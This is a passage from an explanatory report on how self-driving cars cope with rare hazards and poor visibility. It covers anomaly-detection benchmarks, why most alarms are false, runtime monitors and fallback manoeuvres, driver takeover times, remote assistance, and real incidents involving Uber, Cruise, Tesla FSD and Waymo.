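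| REL | Lidar | 97.12% | 10.68% | 11.60% |
| ReinSeg | Lidar and eight cameras | 97.24% | 35.67% | 10.61% |

ReinSeg and REL have almost the same AUROC, but ReinSeg's average precision is more than three times as high. Their AUROC barely differs because ordinary points are so numerous that a detector can rank most of them below the anomalies and still rank many above. At 95% recall, ReinSeg flags about 83,000 anomalous points and 20.55 million ordinary ones, so only 0.4% of the points it flags are anomalous.

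Adding camera images to the lidar system raised ReinSeg's average precision from 30.02% to 35.67%. Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to the images, but most of it does not depend on the images showing the hazard. When they gave ReinSeg images from a different part of the same drive, its average precision was still 34.96%.

For cameras, *Fishyscapes* (2019) introduced one set of street images with objects digitally pasted in and another with real hazards on the road. SegmentMeIfYouCan has an "ObstacleTrack" for small obstacles on the road and an "AnomalyTrack" for larger ones anywhere in the scene. ISSU is a newer and larger benchmark. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on all three benchmarks for a detector that combines density estimates with outlines of whole objects. The results below are for a version trained on the Cityscapes street images, and the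 Fishyscapes figures are for that benchmark's validation sets.

| Benchmark | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | 99.6% | 0.004% |
| Fishyscapes, real hazards | 81.3% | 11.0% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, ObstacleTrack | 95.5% | 0.04% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, AnomalyTrack | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| ISSU, obstacles on the road (still images) | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| ISSU, anomalies anywhere (still images) | 32.1% | 16.9% |

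Detecting objects pasted into test images is nearly a solved problem, perhaps because digital editing makes them stand out. Detecting small obstacles on the road also looks nearly solved, but the 327 test images in ObstacleTrack come from only eight scenes and show 31 different obstacles. Researchers tend to place such obstacles themselves, where they can photograph them safely, whereas a real lost load may be broken, moving or half hidden behind the car in front.

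The detector's average precision on ISSU's anomalies is only about a third of its average precision on AnomalyTrack. Part of the difference arises because about 14% of AnomalyTrack's pixels are anomalous, so even guessing gives an average precision of about 14% there. Unfamiliar surroundings explain another part. When Delić and colleagues trained the detector on ISSU's own street images instead of Cityscapes, its average precision rose to 58.8%. Scores are therefore likely to be lower in a new city than on a benchmark that resembles the training data.

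Pixel scores also give more weight to large objects. A mattress that fills 10,000 pixels counts as much as 100 distant boxes of 100 pixels each, although a driver at speed most needs early warning of the distant ones. Object-level benchmarks such as CODA and OoDIS count objects rather than pixels. OoDIS adds object labels to images from SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes. On its road obstacles, SAFe's average precision is 41.7%, or 66.7% if a detection need only overlap the true outline by half. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that an established detector, Mask2Anomaly, scored 69.8 out of 100 for ObstacleTrack on an object-level measure that penalises both missed obstacles and false detections.

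The most accurate detectors may also be too slow for driving. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels 214 metres. Other researchers have cut PixOOD's processing time to 13 milliseconds, but its average precision is 88.9% on ObstacleTrack and only 68.9% on AnomalyTrack, where it wrongly flags 54.3% of ordinary pixels when set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. ReinSeg, which uses lidar, is also faster than SAFe, processing almost 22 scans a second on a desktop graphics card.

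### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a detector judges whole frames, 10 times a second, with a false-positive rate of 5%. It checks 36,000 frames an hour and wrongly flags about 1,800 of them. If one frame in 100,000 is anomalous, an average hour contains 0.36 anomalous frames, and at 95% recall the detector catches 0.34 of them. The share of its flags that are right is

(0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00019

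or about 0.02%. Only one flag in roughly 5,300 is right. Raising recall to 100% would barely change this, because nearly all the flags come from ordinary frames. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, which is one false flag every three hours.

Pixel rates from benchmarks cannot be used directly in this calculation. Even a false-positive rate of 0.04% means 800 wrongly flagged pixels in an image of two million. The car might brake if those pixels form one patch in the lane, but a simple filter could discard them if they are scattered along the kerb. Two detectors with the same FPR95 can therefore cause very different numbers of false alarms on the road.

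Requiring several flags in a row is an obvious way to reduce false alarms. If errors in successive frames were independent, the probability of three false flags in a row would be 0.05³, or 0.0125%, which would cut false alarms from 1,800 an hour to about 4.5. Recall would fall to 0.95³, or 86%, but about 6% of alarms would be correct, more than 300 times the previous share.

However, successive frames are far from independent. A tar patch that looks like a hole in one frame usually looks like a hole a tenth of a second later. If each false flag has a 90% chance of recurring in the next frame, the probability of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 4%. That still produces almost 1,500 such triples an hour, so the rule helps very little.

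Because of this correlation, false alarms and anomalies should also be counted as episodes rather than as individual frames. With 90% persistence, a false alarm lasts 10 frames on average, so the 1,800 flags come from about 180 episodes. A mattress that stays in view for five seconds appears in 50 frames. If one frame in 100,000 is anomalous, the car would have one such encounter every 139 hours, and about 25,000 false episodes for each real encounter.

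Correlated misses matter more for safety than independent ones. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a detector with 95% recall would almost certainly flag a mattress on the road within two or three frames. But if it misses a grey mattress because the road is also grey, it may do so in every frame. A recall of 95% could therefore mean that the detector misses each object briefly, or that it misses one object in 20 entirely. Benchmarks that pool the pixels of still images do not distinguish between these cases. Delić and colleagues leave consistency over time and the link to a car's controls to future work.

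Tracking a suspicious patch across frames helps more when it adds information about the patch than when it only counts how often the patch was flagged. Software can estimate whether the patch has height, whether it moves with the road surface and whether lidar returns come from the same place. A shadow, for example, should have no height. Many false alarms also disappear as the car gets closer and the view improves. However, at 100 km/h the car travels eight metres while the software waits for three frames.

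Filtering by relevance removes alarms about things that cannot affect the drive. If 98% of the false episodes concerned balconies, billboards and trees away from the car's path, a perfect filter would cut false episodes from 180 an hour to fewer than four. Delić and colleagues used a second model to find road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky, and lowered the anomaly score in those areas to the minimum. Adding this step to PixOOD cut its FPR95 on the real hazards in Fishyscapes from 13.0% to 5.2%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* describes a filter based on the position of the road. The filter beat an earlier method by 4.7 points of average precision on small road obstacles, but made little difference on AnomalyTrack, where the objects are larger and may be anywhere.

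Such filters can also hide real hazards. If the second model labels a flat piece of debris as "road", the car discards the correct alarm. When Delić and colleagues added the filter to SAFe, its FPR95 on the Fishyscapes hazards rose from 6.7% to 11.0%, although its average precision improved. FPR95 may have risen because the filter suppressed some hazard pixels, so the threshold would have had to fall much further to recover them.

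### Whole driving models on rare scenes

An unusual object matters only if it changes what the car should do, so researchers also test complete driving models. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as cyclists losing control, animals on the road and flooded streets. In one sample of 6.39 million miles of driving, automatic rules selected 6,888 candidate miles. People kept about 30% of these, or roughly 0.03% of the total.

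The automatic rules relied mostly on labels from Waymo's own detection, tracking and prediction software. Situations that this software got wrong may therefore be under-represented, although they would test perception hardest. Xu and colleagues partly compensate for this with a "Spotlight" category, for which they used the AI model Gemini to search the recordings for unusual objects.

For each test scene, a model receives camera images, recent motion and a route instruction, and plans the next five seconds. Human raters have already scored three possible paths from 0 to 10, deducting points for danger, illegality, slow reactions, needless braking and inefficiency. The model's Rater Feedback Score depends on how closely its plan follows one of these paths. A plan within a set tolerance receives the path's full score s. Beyond that, the score falls to

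s × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the larger of the sideways and lengthwise deviations, each divided by its tolerance. A plan that is 20% outside the tolerance of a path rated 10 would score 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. The calculation uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and never gives less than 4.

Earlier tests measured only the plan's distance from the recorded car's trajectory, which penalises a model for passing an obstacle on the left if the recorded car passed it on the right. The new score is fairer in that respect but lenient about where the car stops. Above about 40 km/h, the lengthwise tolerance is 4 metres after three seconds and 7.2 metres after five. If the raters give 10 to a path that stops three metres short of a fallen tree, a plan that is four metres farther along at both times also receives 10, although it would hit the tree.

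Scores have risen slowly. Poutine scored 7.986, the best of the 2025 entries that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail. *DriveMA* (2026) reports 8.079, *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.110, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning* (2026) reports 8.135, the highest published score. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, combines image understanding, language and driving. Because the scale starts at 4, a model could reach a mean of 8.1 by averaging 8.6 on 90% of scenes and failing completely on the other 10%. The smaller version of *DriveMA* scored 8.060 overall but only 7.251 on the Spotlight scenes.

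The planned path also doesn't show whether the model recognised the hazard. Raters chose a moment at which the recorded car had already begun to react, and the model receives that car's speed and acceleration. If the car is already braking, a model might do well by continuing to brake, without noticing an animal in the road. Sun and colleagues trained GGDriver without object labels, and it leads their comparison on pedestrian scenes. That is a good planning result, but it doesn't show how far away the model detects a pedestrian.

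Even collections of rare scenes contain few emergencies. *nuReasoning* (2026) provides 20,000 human-checked recordings, selected with the help of an AI model that rated their difficulty. About 81% are in the lowest difficulty band accepted, where the car has to adjust but no collision is imminent. Only 0.4%, about 80 recordings, are in the highest.

All these recordings are also limited because the recorded car never follows the model's plan. If the model steers slightly towards an obstacle, the next image does not show the effect. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car wherever the model steers it, so small errors can build up and a missed object can lead to a crash. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes, GGDriver scored 72.18 out of 100. Bench2Drive runs in CARLA, the simulator whose simplified weather limited the stop-sign study, so it tests the consequences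 of errors better than it tests perception in real fog.

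## What should the car do once it doubts its own perception?

A car that doubts its perception should usually slow down first, because a lower speed shortens the stopping distance and gives the software more time to examine the scene. If the doubt remains, the car can avoid risky manoeuvres, ask a remote assistant for advice, or stop. In assisted driving, it can also alert the driver. These responses all take time, so the right one depends on how far away the hazard is when the doubt arises.

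### From alarm to standstill

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 54 km/h (15 metres per second) towards a stack of plasterboard in its lane. The object detector doesn't recognise the stack, but a runtime monitor, which checks during the drive whether perception is trustworthy, raises an alarm. The times below are plausible but invented.

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor processes an image | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
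| Three more images confirm the alarm | 0.3 s | 4.5 m |
| A backup planner takes control and the brakes engage | 0.2 s | 3.0 m |
| The car brakes at 5 m/s² | 3.0 s | 22.5 m |
| Total | 3.6 s | 31.5 m |

The alarm therefore has to begin at least 32 metres before the stack. Skipping the confirmation would shorten this distance by 4.5 metres but cause more false alarms. Braking gently at 2 m/s² would itself take 56 metres, so it suits problems that develop slowly, such as thickening fog.

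### Comparing sensors and checking the design domain

Some monitors compare independent perception channels. If the lidar and the camera network disagree about whether the lane is empty, the monitor can detect that at least one of them is wrong without having the correct answer, but it cannot determine which. A third channel allows a majority vote, but two camera networks trained on similar data might both miss the plasterboard and outvote the lidar. A single credible detection should therefore be enough to make the car slow down, even if hard braking requires more agreement.

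Other monitors check whether the car is still inside its operational design domain (ODD) by comparing its position, the visibility, the rainfall and the state of the lane markings with the design limits. Such a monitor can respond to fog before any hazard comes into view, but it needs working sensors to measure these conditions. A car that leaves its normal ODD does not necessarily have to stop. Kröger and Brettin cite proposals for restricted domains, in which a car might continue in freezing weather at a lower speed.

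### The Connected Dependability Cage

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, combine two monitors with remote supervision and a way to learn from unfamiliar scenes.

One function monitor compares the lists of objects from different neural networks. It calculates a "Safe Zone" around the car from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, and ignores everything outside. This prevents alarms about objects that only the longer-range sensor can detect. Inside the zone, the monitor compares each object's class, distance and dimensions, and raises an alarm if the differences exceed limits from a hazard analysis. In the full design, the system takes a vote among several networks and drops the outlier before combining the remaining results.

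Networks can also all agree and be wrong, so the design includes an anomaly monitor. It looks for scenes unlike the training data, using methods related to the reconstruction error described earlier. Its alarm is meant to switch the car to a simpler backup without machine learning. The backup groups lidar points that are close together and applies fixed rules, so that a rectangular cluster counts as a vehicle and a cylindrical one as a pedestrian. Gaps in training data don't affect it, but its rules can be incomplete. A person lying on the road is unlikely to fit the rule for a pedestrian, though the backup might still register an object there. With this cruder picture of its surroundings, the car could continue under restrictions or stop.

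If the car cannot resolve the problem, a remote control centre receives an alert. An operator there can view the camera and lidar data, change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send somebody to it. The car resumes responsibility only after the operator confirms that the problem is over.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. For the function monitor, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network labelled the box a truck, while the lidar network assigned it no vehicle class. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor triggered an emergency stop. Two networks that disagree can't produce a majority, but stopping was sensible regardless of the label because the box was a real obstacle.

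To test the anomaly monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, the car stopped, and the system recorded the scene. The researchers then retrained the perception network with the recording and repeated the scene. This time the network recognised the person, and the monitor raised no alarm. Because the scene was the same, the second run does not show that the network would recognise someone lying on another road. Without an alarm, the ordinary planner also has to stop the car.

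The project's sensors produce about 33 gigabytes of data per kilometre, so recording only flagged scenes saves much storage and sorting. But if both monitors miss a hazard, the system does not record it for retraining. Developers would need another way to find such scenes, such as checking a random sample of ordinary drives. The test was only a demonstration, in which Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately and gave no error rates. They have yet to validate the switch to the backup.

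### Matching the response to the doubt

The possible responses range from mild to drastic:

| Response | Benefit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Shortens the stopping distance | Other drivers may follow too closely or overtake |
| Widen margins | Allows for errors in an object's size or position | Narrow streets leave little room |
| Restrict manoeuvres | Avoids overtaking and difficult turns | The car may get stuck behind a parked van |
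| Ask a remote assistant | Adds human judgement | Takes too long if the hazard is seconds away |
| Pull over | Removes the car from traffic | Requires a free space and enough perception to reach it |
| Stop in the lane | Requires the least perception | Blocks the road and may cause a rear-end crash |

A false alarm does little harm if the response is mild. If the robotaxi slows from 54 to 43 km/h for five seconds, it loses about one second. Ten such alarms an hour would barely affect the journey, but ten emergency stops an hour would be dangerous. Slowing to 43 km/h also shortens the stopping distance from 32 metres to about 22, including in both cases the distance travelled in the 0.6 seconds before the car brakes.

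### When stopping is dangerous

A sudden stop can cause a crash even if the road ahead is clear. Suppose another car follows 15 metres behind the robotaxi, both are travelling at 15 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. The following car travels 22.5 metres before it starts to brake. If the robotaxi brakes at 5 m/s², the driver has to brake at 7.5 m/s² to avoid hitting it, which may be impossible on a wet road. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* cites earlier simulations of this situation, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection and brakes in a straight line. Under the simulations' assumptions, this fallback was unsafe in town.

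Where the car stops also matters. Kröger and Brettin consider a stop in a motorway lane more dangerous than one on an urban road because the difference in speed from other traffic is larger. The hard shoulder usually carries the least risk, but reaching it may require a lane change, for which the car has to rely on the perception it already doubts. A separate fallback system with its own sensing would help. It could continuously plan a path to the shoulder, so that one is ready when the alarm comes.

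Once the car has stopped, moving it again can add danger. Kröger and Brettin describe a remote operator trying to move a faulty car from the lane to the shoulder. The connection might fail halfway, or the car might swerve into a faster lane. They suggest that a car shouldn't drive on a road where it couldn't reach an acceptable stopping place, even if it can handle that road in normal conditions. This would exclude some long tunnels and bridges without shoulders, but the problem would be found during route planning instead of in an emergency.

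### A runtime layer for end-to-end models

Stopping is not the only way to deal with a bad driving plan. *Argus* describes a runtime layer that can replace the plan with a safer one and later return control to the original system. The researchers added it to three end-to-end driving models, TCP, UniAD and VAD, in the CARLA simulator. It works as follows:

1. A perception network converts camera images into a map of nearby vehicles, people, obstacles and stop signals.
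2. The hazard monitor predicts movements over the next three seconds. It checks whether the planned path leads to a collision or a missed stop signal, and whether the car has stalled.
3. If four of the last five checks predict a collision or missed signal, a simpler rule-based planner takes over. It can steer around fixed obstacles and adjusts its speed to the hazards ahead.
4. The driving model regains control after 20 consecutive checks without a hazard.

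The researchers used 220 short routes and 20 much longer ones, all with many hazards. The driving score, out of 100, is based on the share of each route the car completes and on penalties for violations.

| Model | Short routes, alone | Short routes, with Argus | Long routes, alone | Long routes, with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.28 | 60.18 | 0.84 | 1.56 |
| UniAD | 44.62 | 68.61 | 0.50 | 2.11 |
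| VAD | 43.31 | 66.98 | 0.37 | 1.60 |

The reported mean improvement with Argus is 150.30%, the average of 53.88% on short routes and 246.72% on long ones. The long-route figure is so high because the baselines were close to zero, and no model completed a long route successfully with or without Argus. The 54% gain on short routes is therefore more informative.

Argus also reportedly reduced violations by 64.38%, averaged over collisions, missed stop signals and stalls on both sets of routes. On the short routes, collisions fell by about half, from 8–11 per kilometre to 4–5. The routes were deliberately hazardous, so these rates don't predict crash rates on ordinary roads, but they show that many dangerous plans still got through. About 36% of takeovers were unnecessary, and the monitor missed about 6% of the situations that required one.

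Argus would also need to be faster on a real road. Each check took about 365 milliseconds, mostly to build the map from camera images. The researchers consider this fast enough because UniAD takes about 535 milliseconds per plan, but a frame in the simulator represents only 50 milliseconds of driving. If a real car needed four such checks to confirm a hazard, it would travel 22 metres at 54 km/h before the backup took over. In the plasterboard example, the total stopping distance would grow from 32 to about 47 metres. The backup planner's settings also treat 20 m/s² as comfortable braking, about twice what good tyres can achieve on dry tarmac, so it might start braking too late.

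The safety guarantee in *Argus* assumes accurate perception, and the method does not cover sensor faults. Glare that hides a truck from the driving model's cameras could hide it from the monitor too. Giving the runtime layer the true positions of all objects raised scores on the short routes by only about 5 to 7 more points, so most of the remaining failures in those tests had other causes. Perception errors might matter more outside a simulator.

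### Making a decision safer than the perception behind it

Some manoeuvres need stronger evidence than others. Swerving into the oncoming lane to avoid an obstacle, for example, is justified only if the obstacle exists and the other lane is clear. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein reduce the effect of perception errors by rewriting the rule that permits the manoeuvre, without changing the detector.

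In their example, the road ahead is a grid of 15 cells, and any relevant obstacle covers exactly six. The detector reports an occupied cell as occupied 85% of the time and an empty cell as occupied 20% of the time. If the car concludes that there is an obstacle whenever at least one cell appears occupied, the probability of a false alarm on an empty road is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96.5%. Requiring six occupied cells greatly reduces false alarms. If perception were perfect, both rules would give the same answer, because every relevant obstacle covers six cells.

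| Occupied cells required | Obstacle reported on an empty road | Real obstacle detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

Engineers set the highest acceptable rate of false alarms and choose the rule that detects the most real obstacles within that limit. If the limit were 20%, they would require five occupied cells. For more complicated rules, Fränzle and Hein turn the choice into an optimisation problem. Some combinations of occupied cells, such as a single occupied cell, cannot occur, so the rule can treat each as either "obstacle" or "no obstacle". A solver chooses the best treatment for each combination. Fränzle and Hein had not yet tested this procedure in experiments.

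The same rule would be dangerous for checking whether the oncoming lane is clear, because the worst error there is missing a real car. With the numbers above, requiring six cells instead of one would raise the chance of missing it from about two in a million to 17%. Engineers therefore have to consider which error is dangerous in each part of the decision.

The calculation also assumes that errors in different cells are independent, but glare or a wet patch can affect many neighbouring cells at once. If all 15 cells were always wrong together, the false-alarm rate would be 20% however many cells the rule required. How much the method helps on real roads will depend on such shared errors, which Fränzle and Hein leave to later work.

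### Handing control to a driver

At Level 3, the car can ask a human to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how long this takes. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

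In the listed experiments, drivers who were talking on the phone took between 2.1 and 3.7 seconds on average to respond. Among those who were reading, young drivers took 3.6 seconds and older drivers took 4.3. A minority of drivers take much longer than the average, so a system designed for the average driver would leave them too little time.

After touching the controls, the driver still has to understand the situation and respond well. Liang and colleagues compared takeover times with the warning times that various studies recommended. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning left another 6 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 240 metres in those 8.65 seconds. Many experiments allow 7 seconds, but some research in the review suggests this is too short for distracted drivers.

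A late alert is therefore not enough by itself. Suppose a van changes lanes and reveals a stopped truck 100 metres ahead. At 100 km/h, the car would reach the truck in 3.6 seconds. A driver who takes 2.72 seconds to respond has 24 metres left, and stopping within that distance would require braking at about 16 m/s², far more than tyres can provide. The car has to start braking while it alerts the driver, and it can do neither if it hasn't detected the truck.

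Real drivers may be slower to take over than those in experiments. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator study in which participants did a memory task and were asked to take control 30 to 60 seconds after automation began. This gave them little time to become drowsy, and because they went through nine such events, they knew what to expect. A driver who has been watching films for an hour might need longer.

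At Level 2, the driver should already be watching the road, but a distracted driver faces the same shortage of time. Warning about conditions rather than objects would help. Minutes before a truck appears, a car can detect that low sun is reducing contrast and tell the driver to watch more closely or take over. But if there are too many early warnings, drivers may treat them as false alarms and stop responding.

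### Asking a remote assistant

A robotaxi has no driver to alert, but it can ask a remote assistant to interpret a confusing scene. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo relies on about 70 assistants, with an average communication delay of about 150 milliseconds for those in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These figures come from a secondary source. At 54 km/h, a car travels less than four metres during the longer delay, but a person needs much longer to notice the request, understand the scene and answer, so remote assistance mainly suits cars that have already slowed or stopped. The answer can also be wrong. Blasting News describes a case in which an assistant told a robotaxi to pass a school bus with flashing lights.

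Remote guidance depends on a connection that may fail when the car most needs it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* considers a car that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain and continues with remote guidance. If the connection drops halfway, the operator can no longer help, and the automated driving system is in a place it was not designed for. The paper proposes allowing remote operation only where the car can still reach a minimal risk condition by itself, using a dedicated system. Engineers then have to prove only that the car can cope with a lost connection, rather than that the connection will never fail, which is nearly impossible to prove.

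Operators also have to divide their attention. In a study of roadworks, *Introducing ROADS* (2025) found that one person could handle several requests at once, within limits, but the participants were alert and rested. Kröger and Brettin expect more mistakes when a long quiet period ends in sudden, heavy demand. Software could help by sorting the requests, and *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes a system that identifies the cars most likely to need an operator.

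### When one cause disables everything

Backup systems help much less if the same condition disables all of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle about once in a million. But if just 1% of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as heavy spray, both miss the same obstacle about 11 times in a million. Adding a third sensor that spray also blinds would only reduce that to about ten. Kröger and Brettin draw on experience from nuclear power, where adding identical backups was not enough to make failures extremely rare. Plants also needed diversity, such as emergency generators of different designs. In a car, radar could provide that diversity in spray.

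One event can also make a whole fleet need help at once. Suppose 800 robotaxis share 20 remote assistants, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, the assistants receive about 13 requests a minute and can keep up. Suppose a power cut then disables the traffic lights, and each car needs help after every 5 minutes of driving. At 40 answers a minute, it takes 20 minutes to serve all 800 cars once. Each car therefore drives for 5 minutes and stands still for 15, so about 600 cars are stationary at any time.

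This happened on a smaller scale in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that its cars can treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from an assistant. During a large power cut, these requests rose far above normal, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, who wants rules that guarantee backup remote staff for such events.

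In the example above, the operator could eliminate the queue by employing four times as many assistants or by cutting requests to a quarter, so that each car needs help only after 20 minutes of driving. Waymo chose to reduce requests. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives its cars more context and lets them ask less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights also triggers an internal alert. Fewer confirmations give humans fewer chances to catch a mistake, so this approach works only if the cars recognise dark lights reliably.

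The order in which assistants help the cars also matters, because one car may have to move before another can. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, observed some robotaxis in San Francisco blocking others. An assistant who handles each car separately could give a blocked car advice that would be correct only if the road were clear. Operators can also prevent such jams by withdrawing cars early. Waymo paused its San Francisco service in November 2026 after several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A pause keeps more cars from driving into the water, but cars already on the road still need somewhere safe to stop, and a hard shoulder or car park may not have room for them all.

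## What has happened when these cars met rare conditions on public roads?

Some cars that failed in rare conditions on public roads did not detect the hazard, some detected it but misjudged it, and others judged it correctly but responded badly. The type of failure determines which remedy can work. A better detector would help a car that missed a stopped truck in glare, but not one that detected deep water, slowed down and drove in.

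The evidence also varies in strength. The NTSB investigates a few crashes in depth, while NHTSA may take years to decide whether a car has a defect. NHTSA publishes recall filings, but the companies write them. Some accounts come only from a driver or passenger.

### Two older crashes

In March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB found that Uber's test car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was still more than 100 metres away, so it had time to stop. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. After each change it stopped using her earlier positions to work out her path, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. It detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but did not brake for another second because Uber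 had built in a delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the car struck and killed the woman. Uber suspended its road tests and later removed the delay.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but here it added to her injuries because the software had located her incorrectly. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

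### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is an assisted-driving system that relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added what it calls a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one, the car hit and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, the agency moved to a more detailed stage called an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine crashes, one with a death and another with an injury, and planned to examine six more incidents. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of FSD-equipped vehicles under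 investigation at 3,203,754.

In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, the monitor did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The missed vehicles and the late or missing warnings could be a common-cause failure, since FSD has no other type of sensor against which to check its cameras. The findings are preliminary. NHTSA writes that the data "raise concerns", but it has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

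Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla found in its analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it installed. It identified no such effect for the other six. An earlier warning might count as an effect even if the car still crashed, so the update would not necessarily have prevented all three. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

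In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after the cause comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. Suppose a dust cloud comes into view 200 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h, and the system recognises it after 3 seconds and alerts the driver a second later. If the driver responds in 2.72 seconds, the average in the takeover research described earlier, the car is by then 13 metres from the cloud. If recognition takes 1 second instead of 3, the driver has 69 metres left and can stop before the cloud by braking at 5.6 m/s².

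According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks Tesla why. Tesla may have made the change because the alert came up too often and annoyed drivers, but an inattentive driver can easily miss a silent yellow message. The agency also asks what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards.

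Tesla says publicly that cameras are sufficient. According to NHTSA's summary of the first phase, Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. That could preserve detail in a very bright scene, but it cannot recover light that fog or dust has blocked. In its July letter, NHTSA also lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. NHTSA also requests the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title is suggestive, but it does not establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

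Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. The investigation still appeared to be open on 5 December, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article from a Chinese motoring account. The article also says that Musk defends the camera-only design by arguing that conflicting sensors confuse the system, and that the FSD version released in November adjusts the car's speed better in bad weather. It gives no test results for either claim.

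### A flooded road in San Antonio

The clearest case of a car perceiving a hazard correctly but responding badly comes from Waymo's flood recall. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in force around San Antonio on 20 April 2026. An empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the recall filing, which NHTSA published, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. Traffic Technology Today reports that the water swept the car into Salado Creek, which the filing doesn't mention.

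At 40 mph (64 km/h) on a wet road, a car needs about 51 to 84 metres to stop, depending on grip and allowing one second for reaction. The filing does not give the distance at which the car detected the water, so the car may also have detected it late. But Waymo describes the defect as the car slowing instead of stopping after it detected the water.

Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. In the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, the company describes the problem as "an area of improvement" and says it is working on more software safeguards. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report because the original did not describe a final remedy.

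The restriction was reasonable, since the flood warnings could have kept the car off that road without any improvement in its software. But it applied only to higher-speed roads, and water was still stopping the cars seven months later. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, which the recall may not have covered.

### Closed freeway lanes

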